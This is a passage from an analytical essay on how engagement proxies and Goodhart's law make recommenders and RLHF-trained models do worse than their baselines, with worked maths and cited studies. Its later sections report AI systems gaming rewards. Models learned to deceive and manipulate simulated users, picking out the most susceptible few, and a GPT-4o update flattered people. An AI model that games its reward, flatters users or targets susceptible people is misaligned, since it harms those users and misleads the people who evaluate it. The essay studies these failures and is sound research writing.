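A recommender that ranks by clicks puts the teaser first. Ranking by watch time puts the teaser near the bottom and the livestream at the top, largely because the livestream is long enough for people to leave it running. An operator might correct for length by ranking by the share of each video that people watch, but that puts the prank clip first because it ends before anyone can leave. None of the three measures puts the repair guide first, though it may be the video that users would be most grateful for.

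Dwell time has similar problems. Judging by the figures from the Gunosy news app, short visits are not always failures, and a single time limit favours some subjects over others. Long visits are not always a good sign either, since someone may spend three minutes trying to follow a confusing page. People also linger on things that upset them. Milli and colleagues cite a theory that behaviour such as lingering or letting a video play reflects quick, automatic reactions more than deliberate ones, so that a recommender using it learns about impulses.

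Watch time can be corrected for video length by comparing videos of equal length, but this doesn't solve the harder problem that people also spend time on things they find hard to stop, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Adding more kinds of behaviour helps only if their errors differ. A lurid video that gets extra clicks may also get extra watch time, replies and shares, so a weighted sum of the four can be as misleading as any one of them.

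### Ranking with surveys

The remaining option is to ask users, as YouTube does with its star ratings. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms now predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts and use the predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that doing so can make users more likely to return. Rankings still rely mostly on engagement because survey answers are scarce.

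Meta has published unusually detailed figures for its survey of Facebook Reels viewers, though nobody outside the company has checked them. Social Media Today reported that the survey had raised the match between recommendations and users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%, but those two numbers come from different measures. Meta compared two ways of guessing whether a video matched someone's interests, an earlier rule and a new model trained on survey answers.

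| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: of the videos it called a match, the share that users agreed were a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: of the videos users called a match, the share that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: the share of all its guesses that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The correct comparison for 48.3% is therefore 63.2%. Both figures measure the quality of the guesses, not the share of videos on Reels that match people's interests.

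The post does not give the share of surveyed videos that were a match, but the three measures in both columns are consistent with about 39%. A random pick from those videos would therefore have had a precision of about 39%. The earlier rule did better, at 48.3%, and the new model did much better. However, the earlier rule was slightly less accurate than a method that called nothing a match, which would have been right about 61% of the time. Facebook had already chosen to show these videos, so random choice here means a random pick from a shortlist.

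Meta then tested the new model on more than 10 million users. The model's score became one of several inputs to the ranking, modestly boosting videos that the model predicted people would find interesting and demoting others. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%. Engagement and survey ratings can evidently improve together, at least from Facebook's starting point, where the old ranking was not already getting as much engagement as possible.

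The improvement in ratings is less surprising than it looks, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same kind of survey. A better test would be to ask people a different question, such as whether they were glad they spent the evening on Reels. In Meta's survey, people rate one video at a time, so someone could give top marks to each of sixty videos and still wish they had stopped after ten.

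The Netflix engineer also pointed out to his critics that if a platform recommended what people said they wanted in surveys and more of them then cancelled their subscriptions, it would be unclear whether to believe the survey answers or the cancellations. He added that few Netflix users rate anything, and that most people don't want to spend effort improving an app that takes up a small part of their day. A service funded by advertising has a more practical problem, because a ranking that satisfied people in less time would show them fewer advertisements. Milli and colleagues are somewhat optimistic, citing an experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile political posts further down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

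## How far is this a case of Goodhart's law?

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control events. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the idea to any case in which optimising a proxy causes its statistical relationship with the goal to collapse.

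A recommender that does worse than random choice is only sometimes an example of Goodhart's law. On the three-item news page, the items with the highest click rates were already the least satisfying when every item appeared equally often. There was no useful relationship for optimisation to destroy, so clicks were the wrong thing to maximise from the start. In the first of the two five-item pools, clicks tracked satisfaction under mild selection but stopped doing so under strong selection, which is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. The law can also hold even when the recommender does no worse than random choice, if the relationship breaks down only after users have gained a good deal.

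### The four usual forms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail. In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score. They consider this unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error. Accidental taps add this kind of noise to click rates. Noise that affects all items alike shrinks a recommender's advantage over random choice but doesn't reverse it.

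The extremal form occurs when the proxy works over the usual range but fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds what they were designed for. Similarly, in the first five-item pool, satisfaction rises with click rate up to 0.4 and then drops at 0.5. An operator who had compared only moderately popular items would have found clicks reliable. Extremal failure can make a recommender do much worse than random choice, because strong selection concentrates showings on the items for which the proxy is wrong.

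In the causal form of Goodhart's law, the optimiser's action changes the proxy without a matching change in the goal. Moving an article from the third slot to the first raises its click rate without changing the article. If the recommender treats the extra clicks as a sign of quality, it becomes less accurate, but on average it does no worse than random choice unless the worse articles start in the better slots. Choosing headlines by clicks is riskier. In the match report example, the headline that hid the score got more clicks but gave users 0.45 units per showing, compared with 0.83 when a coin toss decided between the two headlines.

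A recommender can also change what its users ask for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates one that suggests a number at each of 100 steps to a user with a fixed taste. The user asks for higher or lower numbers, but past suggestions pull these requests away from that taste. The researchers generated 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed in how far they moved the number after each request, and scored them with a test that underestimated the pull. The test scores correlated with the true scores at 0.8, but the version that did best on the test had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539. The paper doesn't report the average true score, so we can't tell whether picking a version at random would have done better.

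The adversarial form of Goodhart's law involves other people with goals of their own. One variety is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. Creators respond in the same way when they add tricks because a platform rewards clicks, and this can make engagement ranking do worse than random choice.

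Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a variety of Goodhart's law in which the optimiser offers no reward. Suppose a propagandist has a hundred messages to spread and writes tempting headlines for the ten he cares about most. Tempting headlines may be uncorrelated with propaganda across the whole platform, but the two are now correlated among the items that a click-based recommender promotes, and the recommender distributes his ten messages for him.

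### Errors with heavy tails

Regressional error is more serious when it has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error. They prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually brings the expected true value back to its average before selection. This happens because a very high score almost always results from a very large error, which carries no information about the true value.

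*On Goodhart's law* gives an example in which items with extremely high scores are barely better, on average, than items chosen at random. Each item's score is its true value plus an error. The true value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so a random draw averages 0.50. The error is usually tiny, but the probability of a large error falls only as a power of its size. With the paper's settings, items that score above 0.98 have an average true value of about 0.98. The average falls to 0.64 for items that score above 2, and to 0.52 for those that score above 11.

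The paper calls this outcome "strong" Goodhart because, among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower true values. Kwa and colleagues call theirs "catastrophic". Both terms are relative to what milder selection could have achieved, and even the worst result is no worse than random choice.

Selecting items by a score can do worse than random choice only if the score's error depends on the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse a case in which the true value averages 1 and the error tends to be larger when the true value is small, as when an empty article might need a more lurid headline. As selection on the score becomes stricter, the expected true value falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. In one version, items that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025. The expected true value falls faster when the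 error has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the error were independent of the true value.

Light tails therefore don't guarantee safety. Majka and El-Mhamdi also treat normally distributed values and errors, and show that the correlation between the score and the true value vanishes among the top scorers while the true value keeps rising. They call this "benign" Goodhart. But they assume that the true value varies more than the error, and without that assumption the result can reverse. Suppose the true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The covariance between the true value and the score is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the score has a variance of 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. Each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by 0.25, so even weak selection for high scores does worse than random choice. As with the click-proportional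 policy, the sign of the covariance between the true value and the score determines whether selection does better or worse than random choice.

A click rate can't exceed 1, so its errors can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out their catastrophic case. Watch time and share counts have no such limit, so a few videos that people leave running all night could dominate a ranking. A bounded score can still lead to results worse than random choice, as the news page shows.

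### Hackable and correlated proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true measure. A proxy can easily meet this definition, even when it ranks items in the same order as satisfaction. For example, three items might have click rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and satisfaction per showing of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. A policy that shows the first and third items half the time each gets 0.25 clicks and 0.35 units of satisfaction per showing, while random choice gets 0.23 clicks and 0.40 units of satisfaction.

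A click-reinforcing rule would be unlikely to arrive at that policy, because the policy shows the least-clicked item more often than the second. Any policy that shows items more often the higher their click rates would beat random choice in this pool. If the recommender had to pick one item and show it every time, clicks would not be hackable here. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxies always exist. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not cause harm in practice.

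If the baseline is uniform random choice, their result implies that some policy gets more clicks than the baseline but satisfies users less, unless satisfaction per showing is an exact linear function of click rate with a positive slope, or either satisfaction or click rate is the same for every item. We can't tell from the definition whether learning from clicks leads to such a policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closer to that question. They start from a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. A measure counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true measure under that policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true score than the base policy.

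If the base policy is uniform random choice, this definition of reward hacking nearly matches what the earlier sections describe. The click-maximising policy in the first five-item pool is a clear case, because it does worse than random choice even though clicks and satisfaction have a correlation of 0.33 across the items. The celebrity teaser on the news page doesn't meet the definition, because the correlation there is −1. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude such cases deliberately. Maximising the exact opposite of the goal would also give bad results, and it would be strange to call that the failure of a good proxy.

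The correlation depends on the base policy, though. Clicks might track satisfaction well among articles that an editor has chosen but badly among everything that publishers submit. If a platform validated clicks on the editor's selection and then applied them to all submissions, the proxy would fail, even if an audit of the submissions would have revealed the problem from the start.

### How far a policy can fall

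A policy that stays close to random choice can't do much worse than random choice. To make this exact, we need a measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence of a policy from uniform is

χ² = n × Σ pᵢ² − 1,

where n is the number of items and pᵢ is the probability of showing item i. It is 0 for random choice and n − 1 for a policy that always shows the same item.

The gain over random choice is the average over items of (npᵢ − 1)(vᵢ − mean(v)), which is the identity from the earlier section in another form. The first factor has a standard deviation of √χ². A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

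|change in average v| ≤ (standard deviation of v) × √χ².

For example, if no item gets more than twice its equal share of showings, χ² is at most 1, so average satisfaction can fall by at most one standard deviation of v.

The loss reaches its upper bound when the policy's probabilities fall in a straight line as v rises, as they do on the news page. The click-proportional policy there has a √χ² of 0.53, and v has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the bound is 0.53 × 0.25 ≈ 0.13, which matches the actual loss.

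Laidlaw and colleagues prove a sharper bound that uses the correlation r and the observed gain in the proxy. In the terms used here, with σ for a standard deviation under random choice,

(change in v)/σᵥ ≥ (1/r) × [(change in c)/σ_c − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The first term in the square brackets is the policy's gain in clicks, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Selecting on clicks is safe for users as long as the policy gains enough clicks for the distance it has moved. The table applies both bounds to the first five-item pool. In the exponential policies, η is the strength of selection on clicks.

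| Policy | √χ² | Change in v allowed by simple bound | Change in v allowed by Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Actual change in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, η = 3 | 0.41 | −1.06 or better | +0.13 or better | +0.19 |
| Click-proportional | 0.47 | −1.21 or better | +0.21 or better | +0.40 |
| Exponential, η = 10 | 1.16 | −2.97 or better | −0.51 or better | −0.40 |
| Click-maximising | 2.00 | −5.12 or better | −3.66 or better | −2.20 |

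The sharper bound guarantees an improvement for the two milder policies. An operator could establish this without measuring satisfaction under the new policy, but to find r they would need to show items at random at least once and ask users about them. Neither bound is of much use for the click-maximising policy, because no policy can lose more than 3.2 anyway, given that the worst item in the pool has a v of 1.

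A policy's distance from uniform limits how much harm it can do, but doesn't predict how much it does. In the second five-item pool, the click-maximising policy is as far from uniform as in the first, but it raises satisfaction by 2.6. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point with a counterexample that starts from three equally likely outputs. A small move towards the output that the scorer overrates inflates the score more than a much larger move away from that output.

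Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea of staying close to a base policy in five simulated tasks. In one, self-driving cars on a motorway earned a proxy reward for the average speed of traffic, but the true goal was short journeys for everyone. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the cars learned to block the slip roads. Motorway traffic sped up, the drivers behind them waited indefinitely, and the true score fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With a penalty on chi-squared divergence, the true score was −1,150, better than under the base policy. The researchers report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true score. A real operator can't see that score, so would probably do less well.

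Another task shows a weakness in restraining each choice separately. A program that dosed insulin and had a proxy reward for saving money could give slightly less than the base policy at every step and still let a patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in individual doses did not improve on the base policy, but penalising differences in the resulting blood sugar did. A recommender faces the same problem if its suggestions gradually change what users want. Each suggestion may look almost like a random choice, while together they give users preferences that random choice would never have produced.

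### AI systems trained on approval

Chatbot developers also train on a record of what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty based on the KL divergence, another measure of distance between policies, usually keeps the language model near its starting point.

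The mathematics is almost the same as for clicks. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(η × score), and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the starting policy is uniform and the scores are click rates, these are the exponential policies from the five-item pools. AI researchers use the term over-optimisation when true quality rises and then falls as η grows, as satisfaction did in the first pool.

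*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests how the causal form can arise. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Training a model against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the 2022 paper, its experiments were unlikely to capture the adversarial form, in which a model deliberately manipulates its scorer, because the models tested were too weak.

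Kwa and colleagues prove that in RLHF, a KL penalty does not guarantee any improvement when errors in the reward have heavy tails. A policy can copy the starting model nearly all the time and, on rare occasions, produce an answer with an enormous error in its score. It can then reach any average score with almost no penalty, while its true quality stays about the same as the starting model's.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models using 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. If the errors were also independent of quality, over-optimisation should not have made answers worse, but earlier experiments had found that it did. They think the errors probably depend on quality, so that the features which wrongly raise a score also make answers worse. This is an inference from two fairly small models, but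 it agrees with the argument about clicks, where only systematic error leads to results worse than random.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models directly on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In some settings, the models learned to win approval by manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

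A personalised recommender that shows each person the kind of story they find hardest to resist does something similar. Averaging satisfaction across all users can hide the harm. If 98% of them gain 0.3 units each and 2% lose 10 each, the average still rises by about 0.09, so the change would pass a test based on that average. The experiment used language models as users, so it shows what this kind of training can teach a system but gives little evidence of how often real people would fall for it.

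OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of release because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Small trials before the release suggested that users liked the new version, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

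OpenAI went back to the previous model, so the episode fits Laidlaw and colleagues' idea of reward hacking, with the previous model as the base policy. But the company had changed several things at once, and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

### Which errors do harm?

An error in the reward doesn't always make the outcome worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on training. An error is usually harmless if the overrated answer still scores below the model's current average, because training makes such answers less likely anyway. Likewise, a recommender shows an overrated article less often if its click rate is still below average. Errors about answers the model rarely gives also have little effect at first.

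More surprisingly, underrating a mediocre answer can help. Shang and colleagues study policy gradient, a method that strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If a mediocre answer starts out more common than the best one, it can take up most of the probability and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. A reward that wrongly marks the mediocre answer as poor prevents this delay.

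This obstacle doesn't arise in the same way for a recommender that starts from uniform random choice, since no item has a head start. Underrating an item can still speed up learning. Suppose three items have a v of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With an exponential policy at η = 10, accurate scores give an average v of 0.47. If the middle item's score is wrongly 0.1, the average rises to 0.49, because the second-best item is shown less often. At η = 1, the same error lowers the average slightly, from 0.361 to 0.357. Both are above the 0.333 that random choice gives.

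Shang and colleagues used their theory to design measures of reward-model quality that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted a language model's final performance better than plain accuracy did, but the relationship was sometimes weak. The proofs cover only a simplified setting with a single prompt and perfectly measured gradients.

Wahi considers three kinds of optimisation that can exploit the same faulty scorer: retraining a model, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and rewriting the model's instructions. In a working system that Wahi describes, new instructions raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by introducing vocabulary that scored well with the judge, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

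A worked example in the same paper has five possible outputs, which a base model produces with probabilities from 50% down to 0.5%. The rarest output has the highest score but a true value of only 0.10. The base model's average true value is 0.31. Keeping the best-scoring of 8 candidates raises the average to its peak of 0.68, but with 87 or more candidates it falls below 0.31, because larger samples are more likely to include the rarest output, which is then selected for its high score.

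When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, every method does harm almost at once. Rewriting the instructions, the safest method in the first case, lowers the average to 0.04. These figures come from formulas that stand in for each method, not from experiments on language models, and a real change to instructions may not behave like its formula. Still, the example shows that the ranking of methods by risk depends on which outputs the scorer misjudges.

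### Where the analogy stops

A recommender that begins with random choice is easy to compare with random choice. A language model begins as a base model that has already learned to write, so developers compare it with that base model. The result can depend on which baseline is used. In Wahi's five-output example, the base model averages 0.31 and a uniform draw would average 0.38. Keeping the best-scoring of 60 candidates gives 0.37, which is better than the base model but worse than a uniform draw.

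For real text, the disagreement goes the other way. A chatbot can become much worse than its earlier version and still be far better than random, because a uniform draw from all strings of words is gibberish. "Worse than random choice" is a useful description of a failing recommender because a random item from a decent pool is worth having. The equivalent for a chatbot is "worse than before we trained it on approval", since its earlier version is harder to beat than random text.

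A language model also has far more options than a recommender. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible texts in one of their tests at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. In a pool of 1,000 items, a policy that always shows the same one has a KL divergence from uniform of only ln 1,000, or 6.9. When the researchers searched for text that a reward model would overrate, the best example was so unlikely that a language model that always produced it would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 from its starting point. An operator could eventually show users every item in the pool and ask their opinion, but nobody can check every possible answer. A reward model's scores for nearly all answers are therefore guesses, and training can search for the guesses that are wrong.

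Finally, a recommender with a fixed pool can't do worse than show the worst item in it. On the news page, that item is the celebrity teaser, which still leaves users slightly better off than seeing nothing. A language model composes its answers, so it can produce something more flattering or more misleading than any example its developers have seen. A recommender also loses this protection when creators, or AI systems working for them, can add new items in response to what gets clicks.
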